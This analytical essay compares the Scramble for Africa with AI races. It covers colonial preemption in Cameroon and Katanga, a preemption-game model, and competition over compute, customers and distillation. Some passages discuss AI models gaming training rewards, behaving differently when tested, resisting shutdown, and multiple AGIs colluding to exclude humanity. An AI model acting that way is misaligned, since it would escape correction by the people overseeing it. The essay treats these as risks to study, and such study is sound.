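# The Scramble for Africa as an analogy for races among AI developers and AI systems

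## The partition of Africa and what is being compared with it

In the Scramble for Africa, roughly between 1881 and 1914, seven European states (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Belgium) conquered and divided most of the continent. In 1870 Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa, nearly all of it close to the coast. By 1914 they controlled about nine tenths, and only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. Competition among the seven states did much to speed up the conquest, as governments often claimed land they had little use for, mainly to keep it from a rival. Those now competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence also worry about rivals, and the comparison starts from that similarity.

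### What happened in Africa

For centuries European traders had kept mostly to small posts on the coast. Malaria and other tropical diseases killed so many newcomers that Europeans could hardly live in much of the interior. During the nineteenth century, the drug quinine reduced deaths from malaria, and steamships, railways and telegraphs let governments move soldiers and send orders inland. These changes made conquest feasible, but historians still argue over why seven states attempted it within about thirty years.

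- 1881: France occupied Tunisia.
- 1882: Britain occupied Egypt, a largely self-governing country that owed a nominal loyalty to the Ottoman Empire.
- 1884–85: Germany, a newcomer, declared Togoland, Cameroon and South West Africa to be under its protection, and the powers met at the Berlin Conference to agree on rules for further claims.
- 1896: Ethiopian forces defeated an Italian army at Adwa, and Ethiopia kept its independence for another forty years.
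- 1898: British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, until France withdrew.
- 1912: France made most of Morocco a protectorate and Italy took Libya from the Ottomans, which left almost nothing to claim.

Private ventures did much of this before states took over. A chartered company was a firm with a government's licence to sign treaties, raise troops and rule territory for profit. Britain relied on several, including the Royal Niger Company and Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, at first disliked the idea of colonies, and when he gave way he hoped companies would pay for them.

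King Leopold II of Belgium, acting on his own behalf, hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to work along the Congo River while Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza was exploring the same region for France. By 1885 the other powers had recognised the Congo Free State, a territory many times the size of Belgium, as Leopold's personal possession. His agents forced the inhabitants to collect rubber and ivory, and a great many of them died. Leopold and the companies are relevant to a comparison with AI because they were private actors seeking profit or glory, and governments then had to respond to their claims or take them over.

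### The AI race and loss of control

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. In December 2026 the leaders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta also competing. The strongest Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. An AI race is a competition in which developers or states hurry to build more capable AI because they expect whoever gets there first to gain at the others' expense. The usual goal is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which is AI far beyond that level.

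AI development is called a race largely because the people in charge of it call it one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. OpenAI has also used the contest with China to argue against particular regulations, such as limits on the use of copyrighted material. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in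 AI by 2030. American technology companies were soon citing the threat to head off oversight.

Whether China is racing is much less clear, and Rendall and colleagues doubt it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its export rules, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. They also cite the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, criticizes the arms-race metaphor more broadly.

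These doubts weaken the claim that two superpowers are racing today, but they weaken the comparison with Africa less, because a false belief about a rival can start a real race. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to compete if the story becomes widely believed. The rivalry among the American companies is clear, since they compete openly for customers and investors.

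Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Rendall and colleagues describe a route to it that begins in training. Developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers may not learn which goals they have instilled until the system is deployed. Testing is of limited help because current models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

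A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do harm without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to resist correction and shutdown. Experts disagree on how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. AGI is quicker to build without regard for safety, so a developer who is racing has less time for the work that might keep it under control.

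### Two versions of the analogy

The comparison with Africa has two versions. In the developer version, frontier developers or their governments are compared to the colonial powers, and the worry is that each will move sooner and less carefully than it would without rivals. In the AI-system version, several advanced AI systems are compared to the colonial powers, and humanity is compared to African societies.

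| In the partition | Developer version | AI-system version |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial powers | Frontier developers and their governments | Advanced AI systems with differing goals |
| Land they claimed | Markets, computing power, a technological lead | Resources and decisions now in human hands |
| African societies | People outside the race who bear its effects | All of humanity, developers included |
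| Main worry | Rivals fail to restrain one another | Rivals come to terms at humanity's expense |

The last row shows why the two comparisons should be kept apart. An agreement among the rivals looks like part of the remedy to someone worried about developers, but to someone worried about AI systems it is the disaster, much as a settlement between Britain and France could be a disaster for the people whose land it divided.

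Few writers have compared the rivalry among colonial powers with the race among AI developers. The journalist Karen Hao comes closest in her book *Empire of AI*, which likens the companies to colonial empires. In the extract on Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, she writes that empires seized resources, exploited the labour of those they subjugated, and justified their pursuit of power by pointing to other empires. In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires* (2025), she lists a "narrative of fierce competition" as the fourth feature the companies share with empires. Hao first thought of the AI industry as a single empire. In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she explains that the book treats each company as its own empire because an empire that claims moral superiority needs worse empires to be superior to. Her argument is about what rivalry allows a company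 to excuse, and it does not show whether rivalry also changes when developers move or how carefully.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, applied the analogy more directly to AI systems in a forum discussion titled *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. He wrote that colonised nations must have been puzzled that Europeans, who were constantly fighting each other, "somehow managed to more or less peacefully divide up Africa" and other continents. He imagines an adviser among the colonised who recommends registering as a nation, signing treaties and seeking protection under whatever laws keep the Europeans at peace with one another. That adviser would have been badly wrong, and Kokotajlo expects something similar with several AGIs, which may compete fiercely and still exclude humanity from the deal they make.

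Kokotajlo (2020) makes a fuller historical case in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, which covers the Americas and the Indian Ocean. He recounts that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against an empire of several million people. Midway through the conquest, Cortés had to march back to the coast and defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro's men fought one another in Peru before Spain's hold on the country was complete, but the Spanish still conquered both Mexico and Peru.

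The African part of the argument needs some correction. No two of the seven colonial powers went to war with each other between 1871 and 1914, so the partition is an example of rivals bargaining in peacetime. That is less surprising than enemies bargaining during a war, for which Mexico and Peru are better evidence. The adviser's plan to use the rivals' differences could also sometimes work. Ethiopia, though very much an exception, had Russian and French support when it beat Italy.

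The economist Robin Hanson can believe that AIs will become powerful, but he doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Humans outdid horses, he noted, but horses did not build humans, and humans did not each start out serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered with an invented island, Atlantis, whose laws let its people use European technology but not understand it. Europeans arrive in 1500 as traders, servants and craftsmen, entirely on the islanders' terms. By 1800 they outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo asked whether the islanders would still be in charge.

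The story assumes the point in dispute by giving its Europeans purposes of their own, as real colonists had, whereas an AI system gets its purposes from training. Kokotajlo accepts that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage if they solve the alignment problem or otherwise limit what the systems can do. The AI-system version of the analogy therefore depends first on misalignment and then on coordination among AIs. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* presents a detailed scenario of such a contest, beginning with a four-way race in early 2027.

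### The scramble for African data

Most people who speak of a new scramble for Africa in connection with AI are referring to foreign companies and governments seeking African data, minerals and customers, not to the analogy discussed here. In the newspaper Business Report, Diphoko (2026) warned of a "Scramble 2.0" in which technology giants race for the continent's data. The Guardian Nigeria's *Epistemic scramble* presents AI as a means of recolonisation through digital infrastructure rather than annexation. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that digital colonialism could result if major powers dominate AI. It adds that for many countries, whether American or Chinese systems prevail is secondary, since both are foreign. An essay for the Social Science Research Council expresses the fear that African states will become pawns in a contest between outsiders and slip back into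 old patterns of extraction and dependency.

A Nairobi correspondent reported in Xinhua's *走笔天下丨AI时代，非洲会缺席吗？* (2026) (roughly, "Will Africa be absent from the AI age?") that some people now call digital colonialism a modern carving-up of Africa. According to the article, Africa has about 17 per cent of the world's people, but less than 1 per cent of online content is in African languages, and only 5 per cent of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing power they need. Microsoft and an Emirati company promised Kenya a data centre in 2024, but the project stalled, partly because its planned electricity demand was almost a third of the country's existing capacity.

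The anti-colonial reading is one of several in African debate. Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026) describes it alongside a hopeful view of AI's promise and a protective view concerned with rights and harms, and warns that the protective view can reduce Africa to a place in need of protection. These views concern what outsiders take from Africans and on what terms. Whether they are right does not depend on whether the outsiders feel pressure from one another, and a race among developers could be dangerous even if none of them had any interest in Africa.

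### What an analogy can and cannot supply

Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), examined how American officials reasoned about Vietnam in 1965. They used comparisons with earlier crises to decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which options looked dangerous. Memories of Korea encouraged them to intervene, but also to hold back from the heaviest bombing, because China had entered the Korean War. Khong also found that officials tended to pick analogies for their surface likeness and to keep them even when the evidence went against them. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how governments use history, recommended writing down the likenesses and the differences before drawing any lesson.

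The Scramble for Africa and AI races both involve several rivals, an apparent gain from moving first, and no higher authority strong enough to restrain the rivals. The differences are at least as large. Land is fixed in place, and two governments can divide it with a line on a map, whereas an AI model's ability is hard to measure from outside and keeps growing. An AI model could also copy itself, which a colony could not do.

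So the partition can suggest mechanisms to look for in the AI race, but it can't be used to estimate how probable any outcome is. The colonial powers divided Africa without going to war with each other over it, but the risk of war could have been small all along, or it could have been large and they happened to avoid it. Kokotajlo writes in his essay that his own cases are suggestive but do not prove anything about AI. The essay also shows how much a lesson from history can depend on what someone has read. After critics stressed the part that disease played in the conquests, he added a caveat that such takeovers happen in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories.

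The choice of analogy matters as much as its accuracy. Kokotajlo remarked that he and Hanson both argue from history, Hanson from steam engines and other machinery and he from conquests and revolutions, and each arrives at roughly the future his examples would suggest. The nuclear arms race, the usual comparison for AI, directs attention to two superpowers and the balance between them. The partition of Africa directs attention to a larger number of claimants, some of them private, and to the people already living on the land they claim.

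## Claiming early to keep a rival out

A preemptive claim is one made earlier than the claimant would otherwise choose, to keep a rival from claiming first. To judge whether a claim was preemptive, we have to guess what the claimant would have done with no rival nearby. We can make a fairly good guess for Cameroon in 1884 and Katanga in 1891, because Europeans had put off taking control of both places for years and then hurried once a competitor was on the way.

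### Cameroon, July 1884

In the early 1880s the Duala people controlled trade at the mouth of the Wouri River, which Europeans called Cameroons. Their leading rulers, King Bell and King Akwa, bought palm oil and other goods inland, sold them to British and German merchants, and kept those merchants from going upriver. The trade was very profitable. In *Legal analysis of German colonisation*, Bandah Panga quotes a German traveller's estimate that prices rose by 500 to 600 per cent over the 80 kilometres between the town of Yabassi and the coast.

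Bell and Akwa wanted British rule. Akwa wrote to the British crown in August 1879, Bell in March 1881, and both that November. They hoped that annexation would settle the quarrels among Duala families, according to Tsogang Fossi in *»Cameroons« wird deutsch. Geschichte einer manipulativen Wegnahme* ("Cameroons becomes German: the story of a manipulative seizure"). Britain hesitated for years. By March 1884 its consul for that coast, Edward Hewett, had been away for nine months. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a minister explained that Hewett had come home severely ill, was now fairly well again and would, with luck, soon return.

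The German merchants had more reason to hurry. Adolf Woermann's Hamburg firm owned 24 of the 48 trading posts that Tsogang Fossi counts along the coast, five of them in Cameroon. German traders complained of high duties and unequal rights wherever Britain or France ruled. In 1882 the German government, apparently worried by an Anglo-French convention on West Africa, asked the chambers of commerce in Hamburg and Bremen what they wanted. According to King's Collections' *Togoland treaty*, Hamburg asked for treaties with African rulers, warships stationed permanently off the coast, and a colony on the Bight of Biafra that would give access to inland markets.

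Bismarck's government gave them part of this. It sent the explorer Gustav Nachtigal to sign treaties, but said it did not intend to set up an administration or a permanent garrison and did not want to be obliged to protect German businesses.

The German consul in Gabon, Emil Schulze, reached the Wouri on 9 July 1884. Two days later the Germans signed a first treaty with a less powerful ruler, Jim Ekwalla. That day Captain Moore of the Royal Navy told Bell and Akwa that Hewett would arrive shortly with a friendly message from Queen Victoria, and asked them to make no treaty with anyone else until then. Bell replied that he might have made the Germans a conditional promise, so Hewett should come within a week. In fact both kings had accepted vouchers for 1,120 kroo each (22,400 marks) from the agents of Woermann and a second Hamburg firm. The kroo was a local unit of trade worth 20 marks.

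On 12 July the kings gave Schulze a list of conditions. White traders were to stay on the river and leave the inland trade to the Duala, and nobody was to take the Duala's cultivated land. Schulze signed the list and asked for nothing in return because, according to Bandah Panga, the Germans' main concern was to get the treaties signed. The kings then ceded sovereignty, legislation and management of their territory to the two firms, in terms that Aitken calls deliberately ambiguous in *Treaty of Protection with Chiefs of Cameroon Coast (1884)*. Nachtigal, who had come on a gunboat, raised the German flag on 14 July, five days before Hewett arrived.

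The claim cost little: 44,800 marks in vouchers, some other presents and the use of a gunboat. But the haste caused trouble later. Schulze had promised to keep German merchants out of the interior, though they had wanted a colony largely to get there. Max Buchner, who stayed on as acting consul, wrote that the British were laughing at a consul so ready to restrict his own merchants, and that only an act of violence could remove the contradiction. The ruler Lock Priso protested against the German flag from the start, and fighting broke out in December. Tsogang Fossi counts more than 95 treaties in the eventual colony, many of which the Germans got with bribes or threats. The Duala suffered most. From 1913 the colonial government drove about 20,000 of them off their land in Douala to separate them from some 400 Europeans.

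Germany would probably have gone on trading from the river without governing it, at least for some years, if no rival had been near. Bismarck disliked colonies until late 1883, and he instructed Nachtigal to claim territory without occupying it. Nachtigal's conduct also suggests that rivalry mattered. On 4 July he had signed a treaty with the King of Togo, well outside the area he was authorized to visit, and according to King's Collections he justified it by saying that local rulers wanted protection against the British.

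Some evidence suggests a motive other than rivalry. In 1883 the merchants complained that the Duala let no white person past the river mouth, and they argued that whichever power held the coast would get much of the trade of Central Africa. They would have wanted the Duala out of the way even if no British ship had ever called there. But that old grievance does not explain the haste of July 1884. Britain's behaviour is even stronger evidence that rivalry drove the timing. Britain had five years to accept an invitation, but its navy asked the kings to wait for Hewett only when another power was about to accept one.

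### The race for Katanga, 1891–92

Katanga lies in the south-east of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 1890 Msiri ruled it from Bunkeya. He had started as a trader in ivory, copper and slaves, and had conquered his neighbours with the guns he bought. Agreements from the time of the Berlin Conference put Katanga inside Leopold's Congo Free State, but the powers had also agreed that a claim needed some presence there. Leopold had none, and for five years he did very little to establish one.

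Cecil Rhodes moved first, sending Alfred Sharpe and Joseph Thomson in 1890 on behalf of his British South Africa Company. Sharpe reached Bunkeya but failed to persuade Msiri to sign anything, and Thomson never got there. Sharpe reported that the Free State would do no better and that Katanga would fall to the company once the ageing Msiri was gone. Leopold responded by sending four expeditions in quick succession. Paul Le Marinel obtained a vague letter that allowed Free State agents into the country. Alexandre Delcommune asked Msiri to accept Leopold's flag, and Msiri refused. William Stairs led the third expedition, and two Belgian officers led the fourth from the north to meet him.

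Stairs was a Canadian who still held a commission in the British army. His orders depended on whether he or the company reached Msiri first. If he found that the company already had a treaty with Msiri, he was to stop and wait for instructions. If he got there first and the company's men arrived later, he was to ask them to leave and use force if they refused. He was to take Katanga with or without Msiri's consent.

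Stairs left Zanzibar in June 1891 with about 400 African porters and soldiers and 200 modern rifles, and took five months to cover some 1,600 kilometres. Near Bunkeya he heard that three Europeans, who turned out to be missionaries, were already there, and for a while he thought Thomson had beaten him. Msiri received Stairs on 17 December and stalled, hoping to set the two sides against each other. Two days later, fearing that Thomson might appear and that Msiri's main army might return, Stairs gave Msiri an ultimatum and raised the Free State's flag without permission. Msiri left in the night for a fortified village. On the 20th Stairs's second-in-command, Omer Bodson, went there to arrest him and shot him dead. One of Msiri's men mortally wounded Bodson, and Stairs's soldiers then went through the village killing and looting. The missionary Dan Crawford described paths lined with corpses,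 some of them of people who had starved after the population fled. Stairs died of malaria on the journey home.

Leopold got Katanga, which had one of the richest copper deposits in the world, but he could hardly use it. Industrial copper production began only around 1911, after a railway had arrived, so he had paid for four expeditions about twenty years before the main return. Without Rhodes, he would very likely have kept waiting, as he had since 1885, although the reports of gold and copper that reached Europe around 1890 might have tempted him to move somewhat sooner anyway.

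Stairs stopped negotiating with Msiri after two days, partly because he was racing Thomson, and that decision led directly to Msiri's death. Stairs could not have known that Thomson was nowhere near and would never come.

### The preemption game

Economists have a model of this kind of haste. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms, but the reasoning also applies to two governments and a territory. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates the argument in a convenient form.

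Both firms can adopt a new technology at any time. The cost of adopting falls as the years pass, so there is a reason to wait. A firm earns more once it has adopted, and it earns most while it is the only one to have done so. Once one firm has moved, the other picks whatever later date suits it best. For every possible date *t* of the first adoption there are then three payoffs:

- *L(t)* is what the leader gets, if exactly one firm adopts at *t*.
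- *F(t)* is what the follower gets, given that the other firm adopted at *t*.
- *M(t)* is what each gets if both adopt at *t*. Until the date at which a follower would adopt anyway, this is the worst of the three.

At first the cost is so high that following pays better than leading. The two payoffs are equal at a date Steg calls *T*₁, after which leading pays better. The leader's payoff keeps rising until it peaks at a later date, *T*₁\*. A firm certain of being first would wait until then.

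Two firms cannot both be certain of that. If one plans to adopt at *T*₁\*, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, which gives it almost the full payoff of the leader in place of the follower's smaller one. The first firm can see this coming and plans to go earlier still. The undercutting stops only at *T*₁, because before that date neither firm minds losing the race. So the first adoption comes when

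*L(T*₁*) = F(T*₁*)*,

with each firm equally likely to be the one that makes it. Both end up with the same payoff, which is the "rent equalization" of the title. The advantage of being first has disappeared, because the firms used it up in competing for it.

At *T*₁ itself a firm is indifferent, and it will move only if it would lose the lead by hesitating. This technical difficulty took some time to resolve. Fudenberg and Tirole handled it with an unusual kind of random strategy in continuous time. Steg showed that ordinary games in which the firms can move only at separate moments approach the same answer as the gaps between those moments shrink. If both firms have somehow let *T*₁ pass, each adopts at the next moment with probability (*L* − *F*)/(*L* − *M*). The more a firm gains from leading, the more likely both are to adopt at once and get the payoff that neither wanted.

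Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, with neither having a reason to move sooner. They also found that payoffs need not be equal when there are more than two firms. The model gives good reason to expect haste where being first is worth a lot and being second is worth little, but not everywhere.

A constructed example shows how much haste can cost. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to whoever claims it, counted from the moment of the claim. Occupying it costs 150 today, and the cost falls by 5 per cent a year as steamships, medicines and rifles improve. The discount rate, which says how much less a future gain is worth than a present one, is also 5 per cent. Write *x* = e^(−0.05*t*) for the factor by which both shrink after *t* years. Waiting reduces the value of the prize once, through discounting, and the cost twice,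 because it also falls. So a claim in year *t* is worth, in today's terms,

100*x* − 150*x*².

| Year of the claim | Cost of occupying in that year | Gain, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | −50.0 |
| 5 | 117 | −13.1 |
| 8.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 91 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 71 | 13.8 |
| 22 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 33 | 14.8 |

A power with no rivals can occupy the territory when its gain is highest. The expression peaks at *x* = 1/3, which is 22 years from now. By then occupation costs 50 and the territory is worth 100, and the difference of 50 is worth 16.7 today.

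Suppose there is a rival, and the loser gets nothing. If one power plans to claim in year 22, the other can claim in year 21 and still gain 16.6. The first would then prefer year 20, and so on down the table. They keep moving their claims earlier until claiming first is worth nothing too. That happens when 100*x* = 150*x*², at *x* = 2/3, or 8.1 years from now. The winner then pays 100 for a territory worth 100. The 16.7 that a lone power would have earned is spent on occupying the territory fourteen years earlier, at twice the price, and neither the other power nor the people who live there receive any of it. If the loser kept some share of the value, the first claim would come later.

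Katanga resembles the example fairly closely, because the loser would have got nothing, the winner paid a lot at the start, and the return was decades away. Cameroon is a worse fit, because Germany paid only for a few signatures when it claimed the territory and hoped to put off the remaining costs indefinitely.

That difference makes the haste worse. Suppose that in the example a treaty would reserve the territory for its holder, who could then wait until year 22 to occupy it. The treaty would be worth 16.7 today. Each rival would want to buy it immediately at any price below that, even though occupying the territory would remain ruinous for another eight years. So where a cheap token claim is enough to keep others out, the rush to make such claims can begin long before anyone wants the thing itself. This is one reason agents with bundles of treaty forms covered so much of Africa so quickly,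 and why Nachtigal could be ordered to claim a coast that his government did not intend to run.

### What AI developers and states hurry to secure

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) applies the preemption game to the race for AGI, adding the risk of a disaster that would hit every player. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything, so the second mover's payoff is roughly zero, as in the example above. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the racers want, and they want several quite different things.

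The most expensive resource is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

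Buying chips is like taking land in that a chip in one company's data centre is not available to another. But the amount of land in Africa was fixed, while the supply of chips is growing. Germany held Cameroon in 1885 and still held all of it in 1913. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that owned every AI chip today and bought no more would own only about two fifths of the total a year from now. To keep chips from rivals for long, a company would have to control the factories or reserve their future output.

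Sites with enough electricity are more like land, because a grid connection can take years to arrange and each region's power supply is limited. The data centre that Microsoft and its Emirati partner promised Kenya stalled partly over electricity. Reservations also serve the purpose here that treaties served on the Wouri. A place in the queue for a grid connection costs little compared with a data centre, and it holds the power for a project that may come later or never. American utilities complain that developers apply in several places for a project they will build only once, as one would expect from the example of the treaty worth 16.7.

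It is hard to say how much of the spending on compute is preemptive. A company with no rivals would still want many chips, since larger models are more useful and customers pay to run them. Only the chips it buys sooner than its own needs would justify count as preemption, and outsiders cannot measure that share well. The same difficulty applies to the Hamburg merchants, who had their own reasons for wanting the interior.

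Business customers are another prize, and the fullest recent evidence comes from American politicians alarmed about losing them. In November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Developers publish the numerical parameters of these models, so anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own computers. The report concluded that firms choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

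Some companies make substantial use of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. It estimated that replacing one of its models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

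The chairmen see a deliberate claim on the market. They note that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised compute. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the chairmen are right, these developers are making a preemptive claim, accepting losses now to hold a market position they can profit from later. The chairmen's precedent is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Congress heard a warning about the company in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove its equipment.

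Several facts count against this. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, and both run the models in the United States, so Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb already has. Six months is a nuisance for DoorDash, but it is short compared with how long colonies lasted. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would itself be a way of keeping a rival out. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the inquiry in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies.

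Giving models away may not be a first mover's tactic. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) that China pursues global dependence on its open models because it is more limited at the frontier. On that view, the laggard is offering cheaply what it could not sell at full price, which looks more like price competition than like Germany's colonial claims in 1884.

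Governments compete for whole countries in a similar way. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of the American "AI technology stack", a package that runs from chips and data centres to models and applications. His administration's AI Action Plan, from the same month, argued that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to America's rivals. The hardware is the part most likely to keep a country from switching suppliers because it is expensive to remove, as the Huawei case suggests, whereas the software is much easier to change.

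Release dates are the least substantial thing that developers race for, but they offer one of the clearest cases of preemption. Google showed a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but held it back from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation at the end of 2022, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Without a close rival, Google would very likely have kept holding back, as it had for the twenty-one months before it announced Bard.

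### How a lead in ability leaks away

All of these are means of building a more capable model than anyone else has. A model's ability is the part of the race least like land, because two developers can have the same ability at once, and neither loses anything physical when the other catches up. A rival can discover the same methods independently, hire people who know them, or copy a model's parameters if the developer publishes them or someone steals them.

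The developer of a weaker model can also distil a stronger one. It sends the stronger model a large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer a good part of the stronger model's skill without access to its parameters or training data. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

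In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the advisory covered six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called the practice "industrial-scale". The House Homeland Security Committee drew on the same advisory two months later. Its report states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way.

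The Chinese government does not accept that anything improper took place. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, in talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

There is little public evidence on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. American policy looks better if others stole the lead than if they matched it, and Chinese developers would rather get credit for their own engineering. If distillation is the main reason, American companies could win back much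 of their lead by catching false accounts and showing users less of what their models produce. If it is one factor among several, Chinese models would keep improving at nearly the same pace despite those measures.

The chairmen's report includes a case that bears on this, although they do not use it that way. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that one can no longer count on Chinese models being safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, Zhipu could not simply have opened accounts and questioned it at length. This suggests other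 ways of catching up matter too, though Zhipu may have learned a lot from the outputs of other American models.

A small change to the worked example shows how much less a lead is worth when it doesn't last. Suppose the territory's value of 100 comes from an income of 5 a year for ever, discounted at 5 per cent. If the income lasts only one year because a rival has caught up by then, the prize is worth about 4.9. With costs as before, two rivals would not find the territory worth claiming until year 68.

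AI developers do not wait like that. They spend enormous sums on leads that last for months. Either a lead of a few months earns far more than the example assumes, or developers expect it to win them something lasting, such as customers who stay or a permanent advantage over rivals.

Leaking also has two opposing effects on how rivals behave toward each other. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, anything that makes following more attractive delays the first move, because the leader's payoff must then rise higher before moving first is worthwhile. If copying were quick and nearly free, each developer might even prefer to let another pay for the next advance. But easy catching up also keeps rivals in the race who would otherwise give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with a tiny head start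 can drive its competitors out altogether. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leap into first place. If it can, the leader has to keep up its effort. Distillation alone will rarely take a lagging developer past the model it copies, but it can bring the developer close enough to pass that model with its own next advance.

### Which AI assets resemble land

| What developers and states try to secure | Does holding it keep rivals out? | What wears the claim away |
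|---|---|---|
| A site with a large power supply | Yes, from that site | Rivals build elsewhere |
| Chips | Yes, from those chips | Supply grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| Business customers | Partly | Customers switch, sometimes within months |
| Foreign markets for a national stack | Partly, and mostly through hardware | Governments can buy from more than one side |
| A release date | Hardly | The next release |
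| A model's ability | No | Distillation, copying and independent discovery |

Cameroon and Katanga are better guides to the assets nearer the top of the table. Power and sites are scarce, fixed in place and cheap to reserve, so developers will probably claim more of them than they can use, and claim them too soon. The comparison is weaker for the bottom rows, because holding Katanga kept Rhodes out of it for good, while the developer of the best model has to start work on a better one almost at once.

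AI developers have to win a lead in ability again every few months, which gives them a reason to hurry that the colonial powers mostly did not have. Once Germany had Cameroon, it could stop racing for it. Each new round of the AI race tempts developers to cut short whatever takes time, including safety testing. Fudenberg and Tirole's game leaves out this repetition because it has a single prize and ends once both players have moved.

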